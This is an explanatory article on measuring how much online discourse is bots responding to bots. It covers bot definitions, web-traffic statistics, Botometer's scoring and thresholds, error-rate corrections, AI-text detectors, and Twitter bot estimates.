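# Measuring how much online discourse is machines responding to machines

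## What counts as a machine responding to a machine

Software publishes part of what appears on social networks, forums and wikis, and other software answers some of it. Nobody knows exactly how much online conversation has no person on either side. That question lies behind the "dead internet theory", which began as a conspiracy story that bots and automatically generated content, directed by an algorithm, were displacing human activity online and would eventually control the world's population. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, traced the theory to a 2021 post on the Agora Road forum by a user called IlluminatiPirate. In September of that year, Tiffany (2021) described Twitter accounts with near-identical posts about hating texting in *The Atlantic* article *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*. The posts drew between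 16,000 and more than 48,000 likes each. Such a pattern alone cannot show whether software wrote the posts or people were copying one another, or who liked them, even though it looks mechanical.

Most people who repeat the idea today leave out the plot and keep only the observation about machine activity online. Alexis Ohanian, a cofounder of Reddit, said on a podcast in October 2025 that much of the internet was "now just dead", and blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". A month earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that he never took the theory seriously but that there now seemed to be many Twitter accounts run by language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, went further and called the dominance of non-human activity "a measurable fact", based on web-traffic figures. Salomons (2026), in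 *dead internet*, took the theory to mean that a random piece of online content has roughly even odds of coming from a bot. Live Science's *What is the dead internet theory?* describes it as the idea that all online activity could be happening between machines.

Altman's claim was about accounts, Salomons's about content and Osmonbekov's about traffic. Only the Live Science version is about machines interacting with each other. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

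### Bots, hybrid accounts, AI agents and AI-written text

A bot is an account whose posts, votes or edits come from software, without a person approving each one. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 definitions from academic papers and several more from companies and US government agencies. Some require the account to be malicious, some require it to imitate a person, and some require only that it be automated. Ng and Carley define a bot, regardless of intent, as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships with other accounts. They argued that the same technology serves good and bad ends, citing @CoronaUpdateBot, an account in their data that posted public health information.

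Other definitions are wider. *A Large-scale Behavioural Analysis of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) counted as a bot any account that consistently involved automation during the observation period, including automation through third-party tools. It also found that popular celebrities use bot-like tools to manage their fans. A singer whose staff write some posts and automate the rest could therefore count as a bot in one study and as a human in another.

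Such an account is better described as a hybrid, run jointly by software and a person. Researchers often call it a "cyborg". In Magdalene's *How Many Bots are on Twitter?* (2022), the team behind Botometer, a widely used bot-detection tool, explained how these accounts arise: owners sell or rent them, hackers take them over, and some users "donate" their login details to organisations that post on their behalf. The team saw a broad spectrum between person and program, and warned that any line across it will produce mistakes. They also separated bots from fake accounts, which impersonate people, and from spammers, which mass-produce unwanted promotion. A person can run a fake or spam account by hand. In 2022, Twitter put fake and spam accounts at under 5%, and Elon Musk disputed that number as an estimate of bots, but it was not clear that the two sides were counting the same thing.

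An AI agent is software built on a language model that decides for itself when and what to post. An agent with its own account is a bot, but many bots are much simpler programs. AI-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, whether a person or a bot posts it.

An account can be automated without publishing any AI-written text. Salomons writes every post on a personal website by hand, and a simple scheduling script then sends links to social media. It is just as ordinary for a person to ask a chatbot for a paragraph, paste it into LinkedIn and post it by hand, so that a human account publishes machine-written text. Many bots write nothing and only pass on other people's posts. Gilani and colleagues found that humans produced far more original content, while bots relied more on retweeting.

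The style of a text also doesn't identify its author. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reports Altman's view that human speech is becoming more like that of chatbots, which makes some real interactions "feel very fake". So if a third of the comments on a forum are AI-written, researchers can't conclude that a third of the commenters are bots. They also can't work out how much text is AI-written by counting bots.

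### Who acts and who answers

An exchange has an actor and a target. The actor is the account that replies, mentions, votes or reverts (that is, undoes an edit on a wiki), and the target is the account on the receiving end. With two sorts of account, there are four kinds of exchange:

- Human to human: one person answers another.
- Human to bot: a person replies to an automated news feed, or argues with an account without knowing that software runs it.
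- Bot to human: a program answers someone's question, or a fake follower pads a politician's audience.
- Bot to bot: one automated account reposts another, or a program undoes an edit that a different program made.

Only the last kind, a bot responding to a bot, has no person on either side. A site can have many bots but few such exchanges, because the bots may mostly interact with people. Some contact between bots would also happen by chance, so researchers compare the observed share with a random-mixing expectation, the share that would appear if actors chose targets without regard to who is a bot.

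Whether text is AI-written doesn't determine which of the four categories an exchange belongs to. Two people who each have a chatbot draft their replies are still having a human-to-human exchange, although a machine wrote every word. Two old-fashioned scripts can trigger each other for years without either using a language model. Whether the first case counts as part of a "dead" internet is partly a matter of taste, but a study that measures only text cannot distinguish it from an argument between two agents.

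It also matters whether a bot is declared or covert. A declared bot discloses that it is software through its name, its profile or a platform label, while a covert bot passes as a person. Researchers can count declared bots from a list but need a detector or human judges to identify covert ones, so a count of declared bots is a minimum. Disclosure may also change how people respond. Gilani and colleagues described an experiment by Murgia and colleagues in which a bot answered questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, first posing as a human and then openly as a machine. Users upvoted 14 of the 50 disguised answers and downvoted 7. They upvoted none of the 13 open answers and downvoted 3. The bot worked the same way in both conditions, but 13 answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Whether a bot is declared does not determine whether it is harmful.

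### One site, several percentages

A hypothetical site has 10 bots and 90 people. In one day, each bot posts nine times and each person posts once. Bots are 10% of the accounts but write 90 of the day's 180 posts, or 50%. Both figures are correct, and a few more assumptions about the same day yield three others.

| Unit | The day on the site | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 bots, 90 people | 10% |
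| Posts | 90 from bots, 90 from people | 50% |
| Views | 2 for each bot post, 20 for each human post | 9% of views go to bot posts |
| Exchanges | Every post is a reply; the bots answer only people, or only each other | 0% or 50% are bot-to-bot |
| Page requests | A search crawler fetches each post ten times; each person loads ten pages; the bots load none | 67% |

Readers of this site would hardly notice its bots, because nearly all the posts they see are human. A ranking system that favoured the bots could reverse this without adding any accounts or posts. View counts also need care because, as Rogelberg noted, bots can generate fake page views, so some "viewers" may be programs. The exchanges row has the widest range. With the same bots posting at the same rate, bot-to-bot replies can make up half of all replies or none, and it is impossible to tell which from the first two rows.

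Published research can also confuse the share of users who are bots with the share of posts that come from bots. Ng and Carley wrote in their abstract that 20% of the chatter about global events comes from bots, but they calculated the percentage of users whom their detector classed as bots, averaged across seven events on Twitter. If bots post more often than people, their share of the chatter is higher than 20%.

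The choice of population matters as much as the choice of unit. The Botometer team found more automated activity in Twitter discussions of cryptocurrencies than in discussions of cats, so a single percentage for all of Twitter describes few users' experience.

### Why web-traffic figures say little about conversation

The best-known numbers in this debate belong to the last row of the table. They count requests, which are messages a program sends to a server to get a page, an image or other data. Browsers send requests on behalf of people, while crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically, send them on behalf of search engines, AI companies and many others.

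The newest such figure is 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. It comes from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar, the public dashboard of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's Radar page *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human internet traffic, and its *Glossary* gives search engine crawlers as one example of bots. A "bot" in this sense is any program that sends requests, even one without an account anywhere.

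Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave a much higher figure in June 2026, when he announced that bots had overtaken people. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) reported the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% people. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, objected that this split covered only requests for HTML, meaning web pages themselves, and that Cloudflare's figure for all traffic was still about two-thirds human. TechnologyChecker's series from the same dashboard supports the two-thirds figure, putting bots at 34.79% of all requests in June. The two measures probably differ because a person's browser fetches a page together with its images and scripts, while many crawlers fetch only the page.

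Security companies report that about half of web traffic is automated. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% the year before, and Chang (2026), an executive at Imperva's owner Thales, restated this as 53% of all internet traffic. According to TechnologyChecker, Imperva measures traffic to the applications it defends, such as login pages and checkouts, where attacks concentrate. Imperva also sells protection against bots, which is a reason to check its methods, though not to dismiss its data. Sources also disagree about when automated traffic supposedly overtook human traffic. Thales says 2023 and Cloudflare says June 2026, but a study of Twitter by Gilani and colleagues had already quoted an estimate of 51.8% from a 2016 industry report.

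Much of this traffic is the routine upkeep of search engines and AI models. Google alone sent 26.91% of the requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI crlawlers, collecting training data made up 47.62% of the activity, while fetching content at a user's request made up 3.66%. One human question can also trigger many automated requests. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen gave the example of a research agent that runs some 20 searches for one query. Location also has a large effect. In June 2026, bots sent 76.6% of requests in Singapore, a hub for data centres, and 11.8% in Mexico, so a high share of bot requests doesn't mean that a country's people mostly talk to machines.

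Even if Cloudflare could classify every request perfectly, no percentage of requests could be converted into a percentage of bot-to-bot exchanges, because a request links a program to a server without recording which account replied to which. A crawler can load a thread thousands of times without posting in it, while a bot that exchanges replies with other bots all day needs only a modest number of requests.

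### True shares and flagged shares

Cloudflare infers whether a person is behind a request from a score between 1 and 99. Its *Bot classes* describes how Radar sorts these scores into "likely automated" and "likely human". Changes to this method can change the measured bot share. On 24 September 2026, the worldwide share jumped by about two percentage points, and it rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspected a change in classification, since behaviour in unrelated countries seldom changes overnight.

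Detector errors weaken estimates of both bots and AI-written text on social sites. Prevalence is the true share of accounts, posts, pages or exchanges that is automated or AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of real bots, or of real AI-written texts, that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of humans, or of human-written texts, that it correctly leaves unflagged. A detector can have high sensitivity and low specificity, or the reverse. Osmonbekov cited a University of Bamberg study in which systems that screen web visitors failed on specificity, misfiring on real traffic with "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. Such systems fail on sensitivity when they let through agents that imitate human browsing.

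On the site with 10 bots and 90 people, a detector with 80% sensitivity flags eight of the bots. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags nine of the people. It therefore flags 17 accounts on a site with 10 bots, and most of those accounts belong to people. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total.

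## How detectors turn accounts and texts into a percentage

Researchers have usually detected bots on Twitter with Botometer, a public tool that a team at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot. By 2022 it handled about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by its developers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022). Many other account classifiers work similarly. People label some accounts, software learns from them how to score new ones, and researchers pick a threshold and count the accounts above it. Choices at each step affect the final percentage.

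### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, so it learns from accounts that people have already labeled as bots or humans. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, started with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people. Version 4, current in 2022, drew on 14 collections totaling 37,575 bots and 26,442 humans. Nearly half of those bots came from a single set of spam accounts, and one human set consisted entirely of celebrities.

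For each account, Botometer took the 200 most recent tweets, plus recent tweets that mentioned the account, and reduced them to more than 1,000 numbers called features. These include:

- Profile: the account's age, the number of digits in its name, and whether it still has the default picture.
- Timing: the gaps between one tweet, retweet or mention and the next.
- Network: whom the account retweets and mentions, and how densely those accounts are connected.
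- Language: the mix of verbs, nouns and adjectives, the variety of words, and the emotional tone.

No single feature separates bots from people, because bots built for different purposes have different telltale features. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) reports that fake followers stood out because they followed many accounts relative to their number of followers, and traditional spambots because of the adjectives they used to promote products.

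The scoring method is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies learned rules to the account's features and classifies the account as "bot" or "human". The raw score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot, so a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees did so, not that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot. So many users misread the score as a probability that the team changed the website to a scale from 0 to 5. Version 4 has a separate forest for each type of bot and another for humans, and bases its final score on whichever forest gives the strongest signal.

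A common measure of such a classifier is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The 2017 model reached 0.95 on accounts from the same collection as its training data, but only 0.85 on newer, hand-labelled accounts. Version 4 reached 0.99 on its own training collections. These high figures don't carry over to unfamiliar accounts. In the *Social Bots* chapter, many classifiers trained on one collection and tested on another did poorly, and some had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they tended to give humans higher bot scores than bots. One reason is that the people who built the collections defined bots differently.

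### Choosing the threshold

To get a percentage, researchers choose a threshold and count every account that scores above it as a bot. The most common choice is 0.5, though published studies have also used 0.7 and 0.8. Other tools have their own thresholds. *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021) recommended 0.70 for BotHunter, a detector from Carnegie Mellon University.

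Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes a more careful choice, for a study of who shared links on Twitter. Human coders classified a subset of the accounts, and Pew picked the threshold that agreed with them most often, which was 0.43. The samples were small. Pew's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* mentions one of 206 accounts and another of 100. Pew wanted an accurate overall picture and accepted that some individual accounts would be misclassified, as several readers found when they tested their own. But the most accurate threshold gives the right total only if the number of people wrongly flagged equals the number of bots missed.

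Changing the threshold can even reverse a comparison. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With 0.7, the order reversed, because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. The developers therefore recommend comparing whole distributions of scores where possible, and repeating the analysis with several thresholds when a yes-or-no label is necessary.

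For users who wanted a real probability, Botometer combined the score with an assumption about how common bots are, using Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

Here P(bot) is the probability that an account is a bot before anyone looks at its score. Version 3 set it at 15%, the top of the range that Varol and colleagues estimated for active English-language accounts with an earlier version of the tool.

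Botometer relied on Twitter's API, which lets outside programs request tweets and profiles. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that Twitter announced on 2 February 2023 that it would end free access a week later. The change halted many research projects. Botometer survives mainly as an archive called Botometer X, run by OSoMe, a laboratory at Indiana University. The laboratory's notes, *Botometer X Python API*, say that the archive holds scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The scores come from a lighter model that uses only profile information. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says that users can also get new scores if they supply the data themselves. Without such data, nobody can use Botometer to measure X as it is now, and the archive has no scores for accounts created since mid-2023.

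### The circularity objection

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that counting accounts above a threshold cannot measure prevalence, because the threshold already contains an assumption about it. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible should call an account a bot only if

P(bot) × P(features | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(features | human)

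P(bot) is the prevalence that the researchers are trying to find. The rarer bots are, the stronger the evidence needed to make "bot" the better guess, so changing the threshold amounts to changing the assumed prevalence. Researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. Those who keep a standard threshold are assuming that bots are as common in the new population as in the data used to tune the tool. The choice matters unless bots and humans hardly overlap in their features, and their Botometer scores overlap a great deal.

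Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts by hand. An earlier study, by Keller and Klinger, had put bots at 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German political parties during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold, 0.76, and got 51.8%. A threshold of 0.5 would have given 67%. They then took every 2,500th account from the ranked list of 270,572 flagged followers, examined the tweets, timing and conversations of these 109 accounts, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer reliably gave a new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum.

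Their second check used a list of 197,971 flagged accounts from Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121 sampled accounts that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors or scientists posting under their real names. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of science job adverts.

Two of Botometer's developers and other bot researchers replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil had labelled automatic news feeds and accounts that cross-posted through apps as human. Some of the "errors" were therefore disagreements over definitions. They also objected to tests on famous people, because staff with dedicated software often run such accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil had reported that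 Botometer flagged 47% of members of the US Congress in April 2018. For the German followers, they objected that the replication used different accounts and a different model, left out suspended accounts, and included manual checks of only 0.04% of the accounts.

The point about definitions explains only part of the result. A person who presses "Tweet" under an Instagram photo has approved the post, and most of the vaccine accounts showed no automation of any kind. Checking only 0.04% of the flagged followers also weakens the result less than it might seem, because a sample's precision depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers. If the 109 accounts were a random sample, finding no bots among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 2.7% of the flagged followers being bots. That is roughly 7,300 accounts, which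 is more than Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess of zero but a tiny fraction of the 270,572 that Botometer flagged. Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to the verdict that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", since the hand checks covered one tool and two populations.

The developers partly concede the point about circularity in their tutorial by recommending that users label a batch of accounts from the population under study and use it to choose the threshold. The same batch also gives the detector's error rates, which can be used to remove the threshold's influence entirely.

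### Correcting a flagged share

Let p be the true share of bots, q the share that the detector flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged accounts consist of bots that the detector caught and people it flagged by mistake:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists also apply to screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of accounts on a site with no bots. If it flags 9.25% of accounts on another site, the corrected share of bots is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. If it flags less than 5%, the corrected share is negative, which means either that the error rates are wrong or that chance has affected the sample.

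The formula also resolves the circularity objection, at least in principle. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the sensitivity to 0.60 and raises the specificity to 0.99. On the same site, the detector now flags 3.95% of accounts, less than half as many as before, but the corrected share is still 5%, and neither calculation requires assuming a prevalence. The objection holds for studies that report the raw flagged share, but not for those that measure both error rates and correct for them.

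Those error rates have to come from the same population as the flagged share. Suppose the developers measured a specificity of 0.95 on people who post often, but many people on the site under study rarely post, and the true specificity there is 0.90. Even with no bots, the detector flags 10% of accounts, and the formula gives a prevalence of 5.9%. If the specificity on the site is instead 0.99 and 5% of accounts are bots, the formula gives only 0.5%.

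Errors can be much larger than this in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the German party followers but just under 4% of the accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. The hand checks suggest that most of the flagged accounts in both groups belonged to people, so the specificity must have been far lower among the followers, many of whom were inactive. If a researcher had taken a specificity of 0.96 from the vaccine accounts, assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 and applied both to the followers, the correction would have raised the estimate from 67% to 73%, when the hand checks suggest it should have lowered it.

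Sensitivity also changes between populations, because a detector trained on one kind of bot may miss another. MIT Sloan reported that the accuracy of bot detectors depends heavily on their training data, and quoted the researcher Zachary Schutzman as saying that existing datasets don't cover the range of bots "nearly as well as people would hope".

Error rates measured on the right population are still uncertain if the labelled sample is small. A detector that correctly classifies 95 out of 100 people could have a true specificity anywhere between about 89% and 98%. With a flagged share of 9.25%, that range alone is consistent with a true bot share anywhere from zero to about 8%. Some studies of web pages use a Bayesian version of the correction, which carries this uncertainty through to the final estimate.

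### How text detectors work

The same arithmetic applies to AI-written text, with texts in place of accounts. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and when it writes, it mostly picks words that it considers likely. People more often choose words that the model didn't expect. Several detectors look for this difference by running the text through a language model of their own. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

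Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with alternatives that a model might have written instead. At each position, the model considers which other words could have followed the preceding text, and the detector calculates how probable such alternatives would be on average. It then computes

score = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

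Machine-written text tends to score high because it is near a peak of the model's probabilities, where most changes make it less likely. Human text is less often near a peak. The method calls this quantity probability curvature, after the shape of the peak.

Binoculars starts from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Low perplexity suggests a machine author, but a chatbot given an unusual request can write text that looks surprising to a model that isn't given the request. Binoculars therefore uses two models and divides the text's log-perplexity under one of them by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. This second measure is a baseline for how unpredictable the passage is. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

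Neither method needs training examples, but Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) note in *When Detection Fails* that such detectors still need some suitable text to set their thresholds. Choosing a threshold is therefore the same problem as it is for accounts.

Trained classifiers, such as Open Pangram and EditLens, learn from labelled examples of human and machine-written text. Most detectors only choose between "human" and "AI", but EditLens estimates how heavily a language model has edited a text. Its developers had language models edit human texts, measured how far each result had moved from the original, and trained the classifier to predict that distance from the edited version alone. This suits the many texts that people write and then polish with a chatbot, but a researcher who wants the percentage of texts that are AI-written still has to decide how much editing makes a text count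 as one.

### Short posts and fine-tuned models

Tweets are difficult for all these methods. The statistical detectors average over words, and a short text has few of them. The random noise in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of words, so a 30-word post has about five times as much noise as a 750-word article. Slang, links and misspellings also add surprising words that have little to do with who or what wrote the post.

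Dawkins and colleagues tested how much harder detection becomes when someone adapts a language model to write like ordinary Twitter users. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change, and generated 505,159 more with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two smaller models from Meta's Llama family. In the main comparison, each model wrote a new tweet from a short description of an existing tweet's topic and stance.

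The researchers also trained each model further, a step called fine-tuning, on either 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019. This took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. Afterwards, both differences almost disappeared.

The table shows how often each detector correctly identified whether a tweet came from GPT-4o or a person. The automatic detectors were tested on equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50%.

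| Detector | Original GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is unrealistically favorable to the detector, since someone running an influence campaign is unlikely to share a private model. For one fine-tuned Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training examples came from a version that differed only in how many tweets it had learned from. Classifiers trained on output from the original models were 50% to 56% accurate on the fine-tuned ones.

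The correction magnifies errors more as the detector's accuracy falls. With equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the denominator of the correction formula, Se + Sp − 1, equals twice the accuracy minus one. At 71.6% accuracy, the denominator is 0.43, and each percentage point of error in the flagged share becomes 2.3 points in the corrected estimate. At about 50% accuracy, the denominator is close to zero and the correction fails, because the detector flags human and machine-written tweets at nearly the same rate.

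The experiment covered only English and two families of models, both now old. The researchers generated all the AI-written tweets themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many real accounts use fine-tuned models. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit.

Detectors can also compensate for short texts by combining many posts from one account. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averages Fast-DetectGPT and other scores over all of a user's tweets, then adds profile and behavioural features. It reached 98.46% accuracy on one dataset of bots driven by language models and 97.50% on another. However, the human accounts in the first dataset came from older Botometer collections, so they may differ from the bots partly because they were active in a different period. The second dataset came from a simulated social network, so neither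 figure can be used to estimate the detector's error rate on a live site.

### Where the labels come from

All these error rates depend on ground truth, the researchers' term for accounts or texts whose origin somebody claims to know. Different sources of ground truth have different gaps.

Declared bots provide the most certain labels. Version 4 of Botometer learned from 698 of them, listed on the Botwiki website. But declared bots reveal little about covert ones, which have reasons to behave differently, and detectors don't always catch even the declared ones. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer missed 60.7% of the bots they had collected from Botwiki.

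Honeypots are decoy accounts that researchers set up to attract spammers. The bots in Botometer's first training set came from one, and Varol and colleagues described them as manually verified. The method misses any bot that doesn't approach strangers, and it can also catch people. Gallwitz and Kreil noted that the original honeypot study had called the accounts it caught "content polluters" and had not claimed that they were automated.

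Human coders let researchers label accounts from exactly the population they want to study. For the 2017 work, four volunteers helped to label 3,000 accounts, taking an average of 33 seconds per human account and 37 per bot. They had examples but no precise rules. Pairs of coders agreed on 75% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team dropped accounts that coders marked as undecided, many of which were probably hybrids. Leaving out hard cases makes a detector look better than it is.

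Crowd labels come from larger numbers of people, usually without training. The human readers in the tweet experiment were 250 online workers, who did little better than chance on the fine-tuned model's tweets. Adding more votes doesn't help if the voters share a bias, and Gallwitz and Kreil cite research in which people tended to think accounts with opposing political views were bots.

Platforms' lists of removed accounts are valuable because platforms can see login records and other data that outsiders can't. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that companies often shared such lists, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The lists omit whatever the platform failed to catch, and they can include accounts that people run by hand, such as the trolls described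 in Ferrara's *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). Treating every deleted account as a bot can therefore inflate an estimate. In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Varol (2022) estimated that 8.6% of the surviving accounts in one Twitter dataset were bots. The estimate rose to 16.6% using profiles as they stood when the tweets appeared, and to 19.9% assuming that all deleted accounts were bots.

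For text, the simplest source of human examples is writing from before 2022 or so, when language models were not yet in wide use. Dawkins and colleagues took their human tweets from before March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers can use such texts to measure specificity, but only on older writing, which lacks new topics and slang and any habits that people have since picked up from chatbots. Measuring sensitivity requires AI-written text, which researchers usually generate themselves because collecting it from real sites would already require a reliable detector.

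Cresci and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for accounts. A fair test would need a random sample of all the bots on a platform, and nobody can draw one without knowing how many undiscovered bot networks there are and how large they are.

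## Automated accounts and posts on Twitter and X

Twitter could pick accounts at random from its own records and check them against private data, such as sign-up details. Its estimate, under 5%, is the lowest of the well-known figures and the most disputed. Outside researchers worked from public tweets, and their estimates of how much was automated ranged from 9% of accounts to 66% of links, with much of that range due to the studies counting different things.

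### Twitter's own figures and the Musk dispute

In August 2014, Twitter told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that up to about 8.5% of its active users had apps that "may have automatically contacted our servers for regular updates". An app that fetches new tweets in the background would fit this description without posting anything, but Southern, in *Twitter Reveals How Many Active Users Are Bots*, and much of the press took it to mean that 8.5% of users were bots. According to Marketing-Interactive, Twitter replied that "bots" was the wrong word and that these accounts could pull in content automatically for their users.

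The 8.5% in Twitter's filing represented 23 million of 271 million accounts. Marketing Week's *Twitter admits 8.5% of its users are bots* (2014) noted that these could include news services and earthquake alerts as well as spam, and that Twitter separately estimated false or spam accounts at under 5%. Three years later, Varol and colleagues still misread the filing, citing it as an estimate that 5% to 8.5% of users were bots.

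By 2022, the under-5% figure referred to Twitter's 229 million "monetizable daily active users", or mDAU. The Information quoted Twitter's definition of these as accounts that logged in on a given day through twitter.com, an app able to show ads, or a paid Twitter product. A bot that posted only through the API would probably not have been counted among them.

Twitter (2022) described its method in a letter to the SEC that June. Every quarter, trained staff reviewed thousands of accounts chosen at random from the mDAU. Several reviewers independently examined each account, using its public activity and private data such as contact information and how the account was registered. They classed it as false or spam if it broke any of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.

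Sampling error was probably a minor problem. With 5,000 accounts and a true share of 5%, chance would usually move the result by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. The definition matters more, because the reviewers were looking for broken rules, not automation. They counted a weather bot that followed the rules as genuine and a spam account run by hand as false. Twitter also stopped counting accounts in the mDAU once it had identified them as spam, so the estimate covers only those that the company's other checks had missed.

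Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy Twitter and was trying to get out of the deal, put the share at about 20%. Ng and Carley report his claim as "at least 20%" of users, while Similarweb's *Bots Likely Not A Big Part of Twitter's Audience* (2022) reports it as up to 20% of mDAU. For 229 million daily users, the gap between 5% and 20% is about 34 million accounts. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, wrote on 16 May 2022 that he didn't believe outsiders could reproduce the company's estimate. Reviewers relied on private data, which supports his view but also meant that nobody outside the company could check the result.

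Similarweb, a company that measures the use of websites and apps, used a panel of people it knew to be real to estimate that Twitter had 40.3 million daily users in the United States in the second quarter of 2022. Twitter had reported 41.5 million. Similarweb concluded that 5% looked reasonable and found no evidence for 20%.

The comparison can't confirm the 5% figure, because a panel estimate can easily be wrong by a few per cent. It is better evidence against Musk's 20%. If 20% of the reported users had been bots, only about 33 million would have been people, and Similarweb's estimate would have been more than a fifth too high.

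### What the error rates do to the 9–15% estimate

Varol and colleagues studied more active accounts. For three months from October 2015, they followed a stream of about 10% of public tweets. They kept the accounts that had English as the profile language, at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those three months, which left about 14 million. They scored these accounts with an early version of Botometer and set the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts.

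The range of 9% to 15% reflects differences in training data, not a margin of error. The lower figure came from a model trained only on older bots caught by decoy accounts, and the higher one from a model trained on newer, hand-labelled accounts. Models trained on mixtures of the two sets gave results in between.

On labelled accounts, the team reported a false positive rate of 0.15 and a false negative rate of 0.11. The specificity was therefore 0.85 and the sensitivity 0.89. If those rates held among the 14 million accounts, the correction formula would turn a flagged share of 15% into

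p = (0.15 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.85 − 1) = 0 / 0.74 = 0

Nothing remains of the 15%, and a flagged share of 9% would come out at about −8%.

Twitter certainly had some bots, so these error rates can't be right for the whole population. A likely reason is that the team labelled 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range, which gave accounts with middling scores far more weight than they had on Twitter. The classifier agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of low-scoring accounts but only 60% to 80% of those in the middle. Specificity among ordinary users was probably higher than 0.85, and the corrected share depends heavily on how much higher. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.89.

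| Assumed specificity | Corrected share if 15% flagged | Corrected share if 9% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | Below zero |
| 0.90 | 6.3% | Below zero |
| 0.95 | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 15.9% | 9.1% |

The same study's accuracy figure gives a rough check on its 9% estimate, which came from the model trained on the older bots. When the team weighted the results to match the 14 million accounts, that model classified 86% of them correctly and 14% incorrectly. If both figures refer to the same threshold, the true share of bots could be as low as 5%, if every flagged account was a person, or as high as 23%, if every flagged account was a bot and the model missed another 14%, though neither extreme is likely.

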